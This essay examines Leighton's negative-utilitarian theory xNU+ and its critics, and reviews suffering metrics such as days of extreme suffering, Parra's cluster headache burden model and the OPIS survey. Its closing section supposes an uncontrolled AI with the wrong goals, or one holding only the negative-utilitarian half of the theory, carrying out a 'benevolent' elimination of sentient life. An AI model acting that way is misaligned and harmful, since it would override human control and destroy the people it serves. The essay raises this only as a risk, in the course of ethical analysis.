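Vinding's version removes the sense of loss, but probably not the preference for the joyful world. If both worlds were free of suffering and equally easy to create, most people would surely choose the joyful one. Leighton could agree by letting happiness break ties, as Ord expects most negative utilitarians to do. This would change little in practice, but he would have to admit that happiness makes an outcome better even when nobody needs it.

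Ord's main argument concerns ordinary trade-offs, such as sprinting for the bus to reach the theatre on time or putting up with the gym. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trade makes the world worse, even though it benefits everyone in it. Vinding replies that many such choices prevent suffering, since the theatregoer avoids boredom and the embarrassment of arriving late. He adds that classical utilitarians face a similar problem, because they would have to say that people should accept 5 units of intense suffering for 10 units of intense pleasure, which people might refuse.

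Leighton has a simpler answer to the bus and gym examples. He thinks freely chosen discomfort counts for less, and he does not want to stop anyone from choosing it.

Leighton's position is harder to defend when someone accepts agony in return for later bliss. Writing as jonleighton, he doubts that many people who had experienced cluster headaches would choose them again, whatever the rest of their lives were like. He also cites the writer Brian Tomasik's distinction between people who imagine extreme suffering, and may even consent to it, and people who are undergoing it. This is a good reason to distrust consent given in advance. But some women who remember an excruciating labour decide to have another child, so experience doesn't always support Leighton's view.

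Ord also thinks negative utilitarians should admire health systems that save as few lives as possible, and he names North Korea as a model. Vinding answers that Belgium and the Netherlands would be better models, because patients there can get a wide range of painkillers and voluntary euthanasia is legal. Vinding's answer fits Leighton's campaigns for access to morphine much better than Ord's caricature does.

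### A thorn in paradise

In another of Ord's examples, an inhabitant of paradise pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. If no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, it would be better to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes than to allow the pinprick. Leighton can avoid this conclusion because he denies only that happiness can outweigh *extreme* suffering, and he calls only "non-trivial" suffering irreducibly bad.

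Now suppose that one child in the same paradise spends an hour in unbearable pain, and that nothing can prevent it except the paradise never having existed. Here Leighton does not compromise. A billion blissful lives would not make up for the child's hour. Whether he condemns a nearly perfect world therefore depends on what the imperfection is, and what anyone may do about it depends on whether the world already exists:

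| | A pricked thumb | An hour of unbearable pain |
|---|---|---|
| Creating such a world | Nothing makes it urgent, but there is no serious objection | The happiness of the others does not justify it |
| Painlessly ending such a world | The "+" rules it out, and almost no suffering is prevented | The "+" rules it out, although ending it would prevent extreme suffering |

Most readers will accept the left-hand column. The lower right-hand cell repeats Smart's case on a smaller scale, with almost all of the suffering removed, which makes Leighton's view of the outcome harder to accept.

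Leighton can soften the example by pointing out that it is artificial. A society capable of giving a billion people bliss could presumably give one child an anaesthetic, and under xNU+ that would be the first priority. The objection works only if the child's pain can't be removed without losing the bliss. Ord's readers may be imagining a world in which somebody could help the child, and correctly concluding that nobody should abolish a civilisation when a doctor could relieve the pain.

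But the real world is closer to the artificial example than this suggests, because any large population will, over a long period, include some people in agony whom nobody reaches in time. Leighton told Sentientism that the problem is solvable and that a flourishing future is possible "if we use technology correctly". If some extreme suffering always remains, he can say only that people will want to flourish anyway, not that the flourishing makes up for it.

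### Lives that never begin

Leighton thinks there is no need to create people, because those who never exist don't miss anything. This follows from his view of urgency. In *The Tango of Ethics* he calls "unfounded" the claim that, because morality is about increasing value, there is a moral obligation to bring happy people into existence. Many people who are not negative utilitarians would agree, and few couples who decide against a third child think they have wronged anyone.

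He takes the same view of prolonging existence, which he says has no inherent urgency "except to the extent that not doing so creates suffering". This is less convincing for people who are already alive. If a contented hermit with forty good years ahead of him dies painlessly and unexpectedly in his sleep, and nobody grieves, most people would say that he lost something important. Vinding notes that some negative utilitarians count a thwarted preference for living as bad in itself, even if nobody feels anything. Leighton cannot easily agree, because he holds that only suffering is urgent and treats suffering as an experience. He can only say that a society that did not respect the desire to live would create a great deal of fear and grief.

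Chapter 10 of the book also discusses the idea of "a life worth living". Writing as jonleighton, Leighton says he does not find it very useful as an objective concept, because it could suggest that it is worthwhile to create people and animals who will pass through "bottlenecks of unbearableness". Someone with cluster headaches may rate life as fairly good between attacks. Leighton believes the rating but treats it as a story the person tells about their life, partly to cope, and the attacks are just as unbearable however the person rates their life.

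This separates the question of whether someone is glad to be alive from the question of whether a life like theirs is a good reason to create more such lives. Health economists tend to conflate the two. A patient can answer the first question but can't answer the second on behalf of a future person. Still, Leighton trusts patients when they rate their pain at 9 out of 10, but attributes their satisfaction with life partly to bias. He can defend the difference, since a pain rating describes a state and a satisfaction rating evaluates a whole life. But a patient who has experienced both the attacks and the years between them is better placed than anyone to say whether those years were worth the attacks, at least for herself.

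In a chapter 10 section heading, Leighton calls the wish to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) "an intuition with conditions". The main condition, he explained when he announced the book, is that a future must encode and reflect the prevention of extreme suffering to be "a reasonable one to try to preserve". A classical utilitarian who expects future lives to be good on balance wants to prevent extinction mainly because so many of those lives would be lost. For Leighton, the lost lives create no urgency, though nuclear war or a pandemic would still be terrible because of how people would die and what the survivors would endure. Given a choice between a peaceful end and a future with vast numbers of people and animals in agony, he would see little reason to favour the future except that people want it.

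Leighton does not say how strictly the condition applies. A government might cut extreme suffering by 99 percent and still leave millions of cases. In the paper he recommends reducing it progressively, which suggests that a future can be worth protecting while it is still improving. Read strictly, his principle that existence does not justify extreme suffering would disqualify nearly every realistic future.

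### The Repugnant Conclusion

Classical utilitarians have a problem of their own with creating lives. Compare ten billion people who each have 100 units of well-being with two trillion people who each have 1 unit and whose lives are barely worth living. The first population has one trillion units in total and the second has two trillion, so a classical utilitarian has to prefer the second. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

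Leighton avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by refusing to add up happiness across a population. If the two trillion drab lives contain more suffering, especially extreme suffering, the smaller population is better. But if they contain only mild pleasures and no suffering, he has no ground for calling either population better, even though most people find it obvious that the ten billion wonderful lives are preferable.

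Leighton's position is much stronger on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. As Vinding points out, a classical utilitarian would consider adding lives full of extreme suffering an improvement, provided that enough tiny pleasures came with them. Leighton can reject this without qualification.

Classical utilitarianism and xNU+ both lead to conclusions about population that most people dislike. A classical utilitarian has to accept agony for the sake of enough small pleasures, while Leighton has to say that an empty planet would have been better than a nearly perfect one with a single unbearable hour. Leighton's conclusion seems easier to accept when nothing exists yet, because no one exists to object, but it is much harder to accept once the planet is full of people who love their lives.

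### Prioritarianism

Ord suggests that people drawn to negative utilitarianism may really be prioritarians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), prioritarians rank outcomes by giving extra weight to gains and losses in well-being for people who have less of it. For example, if moral value is the square root of well-being, a gain of 5 units for someone at 4 counts as much as a gain of 17 for someone at 64, because each adds 1 unit of moral value (from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9).

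Leighton shares this concern for the worst off but differs from prioritarians in two ways. First, a prioritarian of this kind gives happiness some weight, so enough small gains for people who are already happy will outweigh one person's agony. Second, a prioritarian may judge how badly off people are by their lives as a whole, whereas Leighton looks at the suffering itself. A rich, popular man having a cluster headache is not badly off by most measures, but Leighton considers his pain as urgent as anyone else's.

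Ord proposes a test in which you can either spare a very happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers the second, he says, is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off. Vinding objects that readers will assume the happiness also relieves some of the wretched person's misery. He proposes a choice between preventing *extreme* suffering in an otherwise fortunate life and giving wretched people pleasures that don't relieve their misery, and he suspects that most people would prevent the suffering.

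Vinding and Ord each chose the intensity of suffering that suits his case. Leighton does not have to pick between their results, because the "x" in xNU+ makes intensity decisive. He would prevent the agony in Vinding's version, and he could reasonably help the wretched person in Ord's, because cheering someone up usually relieves misery in real life.

Prioritarians don't escape the Repugnant Conclusion either. If they add up the square roots in the earlier example, ten billion people with 100 units each have a total moral value of 100 billion. More than 100 billion people with 1 unit each would then be better, whereas a classical utilitarian would need more than a trillion. Knutsson expects prioritarians to be about as vulnerable to arguments like Smart's as classical utilitarians are. Someone who finds these results unacceptable would avoid some problems by moving from xNU+ to prioritarianism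 but take on others.

### What the "+" can answer

The "+" works well against objections about how people may live. Leighton does not forbid the gym, the theatre or a third child, which is enough to answer the complaint that negative utilitarians would. Smart's objection also concerns which outcome is better, and the "+" does not change that ranking.

Knutsson examines a similar defence, that people produce the best results by adopting firm rules, such as never killing, instead of calculating each time. He does not think this answers the objection, because an act can break a good rule and still have the best result. The best rules may also differ from person to person, and a president or dictator might do the most good by being willing to make an exception when the stakes are vast. And if people should ever calculate, they should presumably do so when the whole future is at stake. Part of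 this criticism does not apply to Leighton, since he never calls the killing right. But he cannot easily appeal to uncertainty, because he thinks large existential questions are among the clearest.

Leighton's practical reasons for the "+" also fail in Smart's example, because after the ruler fires, nobody is left to be frustrated, fight back or reject the theory. The usual horror at killing will hold back a ruler who feels it, and Leighton would want that horror respected. But he has no further argument against a ruler who doesn't feel it, whereas someone who believes in a right not to be killed would still call the act murder.

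## How was the book received, and what has been done with its ideas?

*The Tango of Ethics* has had little public discussion since it came out in January 2023. No independent review seems to have appeared. Three people endorsed the book: Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about superintelligent AI; and Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering.

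The three endorsements are promotional and don't examine the book's arguments. Crisp comes closest to a philosophical judgment. He thinks nearly everyone should give "much greater weight to the prevention of severe suffering", and that the book offers many suggestive arguments for this. A prioritarian could agree, and Crisp takes no position on whether happiness can make up for agony. Vinding praises the book as radical but pragmatic, though he already shared many of its premises.

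Leighton presented his ideas at EAGxAustralia 2023, a regional conference for effective altruists. When he announced the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, the replies were friendly and short. One reader was looking forward to the parts on measuring suffering and on artificial suffering. Measuring suffering has since attracted more work than the theory itself.

Much of that work comes from Alfredo Parra of the Qualia Research Institute. His *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (2024) uses two measures of suffering that Leighton proposes in the book's last chapter. Parra is a sympathetic reader. He thanks Leighton for comments on the study, and in the discussion under a later post, *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering* (2025), he told a commenter that his own views are close to xNU+.

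### What the usual health measures leave out

Leighton objects to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) themselves, as well as to adding them up across people. In *The Tango of Ethics*, he points out that a health service guided mainly by QALYs would prioritize saving a 40-year-old over a 60-year-old, and a healthy athlete over someone of the same age with diabetes. Pain matters in this system only because it makes a year of life worth less. Some versions give negative values to states worse than death, but they still combine suffering and happiness into one total.

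The World Health Organization uses a different unit, the Disability-Adjusted Life-Year (DALY). It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Leighton objects that how disabled someone is often doesn't reflect how much they suffer. A baby born without part of its brain is completely disabled but apparently doesn't suffer, while someone with cluster headaches may function well between attacks. If a patient kills herself to escape pain, the years she loses can add more to the DALY total than the pain did.

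He also distrusts the weights, because they come from healthy people comparing conditions they have never had. Parra quotes an example from a 2020 report on pain, in which the weight for terminal cancer is 0.569 without pain relief and 0.540 with it, implying that pain relief hardly improves a dying patient's condition.

The newer Wellbeing-Adjusted Life-Year (WELLBY) is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Leighton considers it an improvement because it relies on how people feel about their lives. But every one-point change counts equally. Writing as jonleighton, he argues that reducing someone's pain from a true 10 to an 8 probably matters far more than reducing it from 3 to 1, even if the worse pain is much briefer.

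Any measure that counts in years gives almost no weight to short agonies. Parra asks readers to imagine an hour of invasive surgery without anaesthetic, with no risk of death and no pain afterwards. Even at the maximum disability weight of 1, that hour comes to about 0.0001 DALYs, yet most people would do almost anything to avoid it.

### Counting days of extreme suffering

In 2018 a *Lancet* commission on palliative care proposed a Suffering-Adjusted Life-Year modelled on the DALY. Leighton would leave out the years lost to early death, since these don't directly contribute to suffering, and keep only Years Lived with Suffering. He also proposes two stricter measures, Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) for suffering of about 7/10 and above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) for about 9/10 and above. He counts extreme suffering in days so that even brief episodes show up.

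As an invented illustration, suppose a health ministry can help either 1,000 people who would otherwise suffer at 3/10 for a year or 10 people who would suffer at 10/10 for a year:

| Measure | 1,000 people at 3/10 | 10 people at 10/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of suffering, weighted by intensity | 300 | 10 |
| Years Lived with Severe Suffering | 0 | 10 |
| Days Lived with Extreme Suffering | 0 | 3,650 |

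The weighted total favours the thousand by thirty to one, but all the days of extreme suffering belong to the ten. Leighton wants the ministry to consider the measures side by side. He says the aim is to make the worst suffering more visible, without shifting major resources away from patients in moderate pain. This is a modest aim for someone who thinks no number of mild pains can equal an agony. A ministry that gave serious weight to the last row would presumably move some money, unless helping the ten cost very little.

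Someone who adds up suffering could also favour the ten by using steeper weights. If each point on the scale counted twice as much as the one below it, a year at 10/10 would count 128 times as much as a year at 3/10, and the ten would outweigh the thousand by 1,280 to 1,000. But with 2,000 people at 3/10, the ranking would flip back. jonleighton considers such totals arbitrary whatever the weights.

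His cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary too. A thousand people suffering at 8.9/10 for a year add nothing to the measure of days of extreme suffering, although they count in the measure of severe suffering. Above each cut-off, the measures add time together, so 365 people in agony for a day count the same as one person in agony for a year.

### The burden of cluster headaches

Cluster headaches are a good test for these measures because they are rare, brief and excruciating. Most attacks last between 15 minutes and three hours. They usually come three or four times a day for some weeks and then stop for months or years, but about a fifth of patients have a chronic form with little or no respite.

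Parra estimated the global burden by multiplying prevalence, frequency, duration and intensity. He used a prevalence of 53 per 100,000, taken from a meta-analysis of 16 studies, or about 3 million adults, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 5.4 million. He then simulated 3,036 patients, divided into four groups by whether they had the chronic form and had access to treatment, and scaled up the results.

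In the simulation, patients worldwide spend about 74,200 person-years in pain every year, including about 46,200 at 7/10 or above and 13,600 at 9/10 or above. The last figure equals nearly 5 million days of extreme suffering. Untreated chronic patients spend an average of 596 hours a year in pain, compared with 99 for treated episodic patients. In a later journal article, Parra and his co-authors lowered the totals to about 36,000 years lived with severe suffering (YLSS) and 3.1 million days lived with extreme suffering (DLES).

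Migraine accounts for 43 million DALYs a year. Even if every hour of cluster headache pain had the maximum disability weight, its total would be 74,200, nearly 600 times smaller. This supports Leighton's complaint that a standard ranking can almost completely hide rare but extreme pain.

The intensity figures are the weakest part of the model, and Parra rates his confidence in them as medium-low. In a survey of 1,604 patients, the average rating for cluster headache pain was 9.7, but people rating from memory tend to think of their worst attacks. Parra therefore relied on three small studies in which patients recorded attacks as they happened. In one, 69 percent of 42 patients rated a typical attack at 9 or above. In another, with 57 patients and 500 attacks, the median rating was about 7, and most of those patients had treatment. The estimated number of days above a 9/10 cut-off depends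 heavily on how a researcher combines such results.

The 43 percent figure for access to treatment is also uncertain, because Parra had survey data for the European Union but little for the rest of the world, so he made assumptions about poorer regions. He also treats pain and suffering as interchangeable at the top of the scale, which seems reasonable during an attack but leaves out the dread between attacks.

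Parra took the measures from Leighton but does not rely on xNU+. He also tests the kind of total that Leighton rejects, asking how steeply the weight given to pain would have to rise with intensity for cluster headaches to outweigh migraine. In his main example, each point on the scale has to count about six times as much as the one below, so the top counts millions of times more than the bottom. Researchers who think pain varies very widely put their central estimate nearer to ten thousand times, which would still leave migraine as the larger burden in his example. It is much easier to argue for putting cluster headaches first if one ignores pain below 7/10 or gives priority to the most extreme pain, as Leighton does.

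### The OPIS survey

Leighton's organisation, OPIS, tried the more direct method of asking people how much they suffer. From September 2024 to March 2025, it ran an online pilot survey covering more than 110 diseases, conditions and experiences. The 485 respondents rated their present suffering, pain, happiness and life satisfaction. They also chose up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering and estimated how much time in a year they had spent at 4/10 and above, 7/10 and above, and 9/10 and above. The survey produced 595 usable sets of estimates.

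Respondents often reported extreme suffering from conditions most people regard as fairly mild. The 13 who chose tinnitus estimated an average of 119 days of extreme suffering a year, and nine who chose loneliness estimated 90. The average for depression was 25 days, based on 72 usable answers. These figures do not describe typical patients, because many respondents came from support groups, and only 11 of the 230 who had ever experienced loneliness chose it as a major source of suffering. Respondents also rated their life satisfaction at an average of 4.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 in the OECD countries where most of them lived.

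Cluster headaches allow a comparison with Parra's model. The 45 survey respondents with usable answers estimated an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year, which would mean roughly 500 million days worldwide. Leighton concluded that they had overestimated, partly by treating long stretches of time as if they were as intense as the attacks. He calculated what patients would experience with three hours of severe attacks a day, for three months a year in the episodic form and all year in the chronic form. As a rough check, four of 42 cluster headache patients rated their suffering at 9 or 10 while filling in the survey. If that share held all year, it would average about 35 days per patient.

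| Method | Days of extreme suffering per patient per year |
|---|---|
| Respondents' memories of a year | 112 |
| Share at 9/10 or above while answering, extended to a year | about 35 |
| Leighton's three-hours-a-day calculation | about 17 |
| Parra's 2024 model | about 1.6 |
| The later journal article | about 1 |

The highest figure is over a hundred times the lowest. This is partly because Parra models the pain of attacks, allows for milder ones and includes treated patients, whereas the survey also captures anxiety and trauma. But Leighton thinks the true figure is probably more than a tenth of the respondents' estimate, which would still make it far higher than Parra's. A health ministry could not yet use DLES to compare cluster headaches with another disease, because the choice of method might affect the result more than the difference between the diseases.

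The survey gives firmer support to Leighton's criticism of life satisfaction as a measure. Across all respondents, people who suffered more tended to be less satisfied with their lives, but with many exceptions (a correlation of −0.52). Current cluster headache patients had an average life satisfaction of 5.5, slightly above the average for the whole sample. A programme that measured only life satisfaction could easily overlook them.

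For a larger survey, Leighton plans to ask about shorter periods, such as a typical day or the past week, so that respondents don't have to add up a year of suffering in their heads.

### Comparing people and hours

Forum readers mostly welcomed the attempt to measure suffering, but several questioned the scale. One disliked assigning numbers to things that have no natural numerical meaning and preferred to treat the scores as categories. jonleighton largely agreed, replying that the numbers can stand for categories such as "severe" and "extreme", and that problems arise when people treat them as quantities of a unit.

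Categories still have to mean the same thing to different people, and the evidence suggests that they don't. In the international survey, 663 cluster headache patients also had migraines, which they rated at only 5.4 out of 10 on average. A migraine patient who has never felt anything worse might honestly say 9. Leighton suggests that researchers could calibrate the scale using people who have had several painful conditions, or define 10/10 as suffering so bad that the person would choose to die at that moment if they could.

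These proposals can give different answers. Patients in the same survey rated labour pain at 7.2, so on a scale calibrated by them, an average labour would add nothing to the days of extreme suffering. Under the other definition, which matches the threshold for extreme suffering in Leighton's ethics, a labour that the woman found literally unbearable would count in full.

Someone who had written a report on pain relief asked how to construct the new measures and whether the public or patients would do the rating. They expected the best measure to involve asking people who suffer extremely. jonleighton replied that self-evaluation is essential. He added that asking people how many years of life they would give up to be cured can help rank conditions, but cannot replace direct ratings of intensity.

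Another commenter asked whether an hour of suffering on each of two days is worse than two hours on one day. Leighton's measures count them equally, and he doesn't seem to have answered. Parra doubts that suffering adds up so simply, because many cluster headache patients cope thanks to the breaks between attacks, and suicidality is higher among those with the chronic form.

The hardest challenge was about funding priorities. A reader imagined offering cluster headache patients who rate their lives at 5/10 the chance to swap places with someone in a poor country who rates life at 2/10 but has no such attacks. If the patients refused, the reader asked, why should money go to them first? Leighton answered that people could choose meaningfully only if they had lived both lives, and that in practice charities can help both groups. This is a fair reply about charity as a whole, but it doesn't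 help a donor decide where to give a single grant.

Parra wants governments to go further and decide how much they would pay to prevent a day of extreme suffering, as they already do for QALYs. He suggests starting from what they spend on anaesthesia or pay to torture victims, but doesn't propose a figure. He also thinks reducing such days should be any government's top health priority, and expects this to be affordable because morphine and several treatments for cluster headaches are cheap. In reply to a commenter, he said that a utilitarian who maximises expected happiness minus suffering probably wouldn't agree.

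### Governance and artificial intelligence

OPIS has moved from particular campaigns towards advising governments more generally. In 2025 it published Leighton's *Compassionate Governance: A Strategic Guide to Preventing and Alleviating Global Suffering*, which continues the subject of a section in the last chapter of *The Tango of Ethics* on blueprints for government based on xNU+. Leighton's magazine article *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* brings the same concern to policymakers, with examples from dying patients without morphine to autonomous weapons.

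The book's last chapter also has a section on embedding xNU+ in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans across most intellectual tasks. In his later journal paper, Leighton considers whether AI systems might themselves suffer. He is unsure whether present computers could be conscious, but calls a moratorium on creating systems that might have conscious experiences "a sensible proposition". He mentions xNU+ elsewhere in the paper, but bases this proposal on the badness of intense suffering and on precaution, both of which people who reject xNU+ could accept.

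In July 2026 Leighton and David Veldran released a paper on AI and large-scale suffering. Their forum announcement, *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026), divides the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. An AI of the last kind might expand factory farming because people want cheap meat, or pursue targets that leave out suffering. Leighton and Veldran therefore argue that aligning AI with society's current values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". They do not mention xNU+ in the announcement, though the argument fits it well. Their remedies include responsible human control, which would guard against uncontrolled AI but leave decisions to people who hold the values Leighton and Veldran criticize.

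The "benevolent" elimination of sentient life is one of the dangers that jonleighton and david-veldran list for AI with the wrong goals. An AI that adopted only the negative utilitarian part of xNU+ might do this. Even with the "+", an AI might be no more restrained than Smart's ruler would be if he felt no horror at killing. Its designers would therefore have to make the "+" a firm rule and decide which human intuitions it covers.
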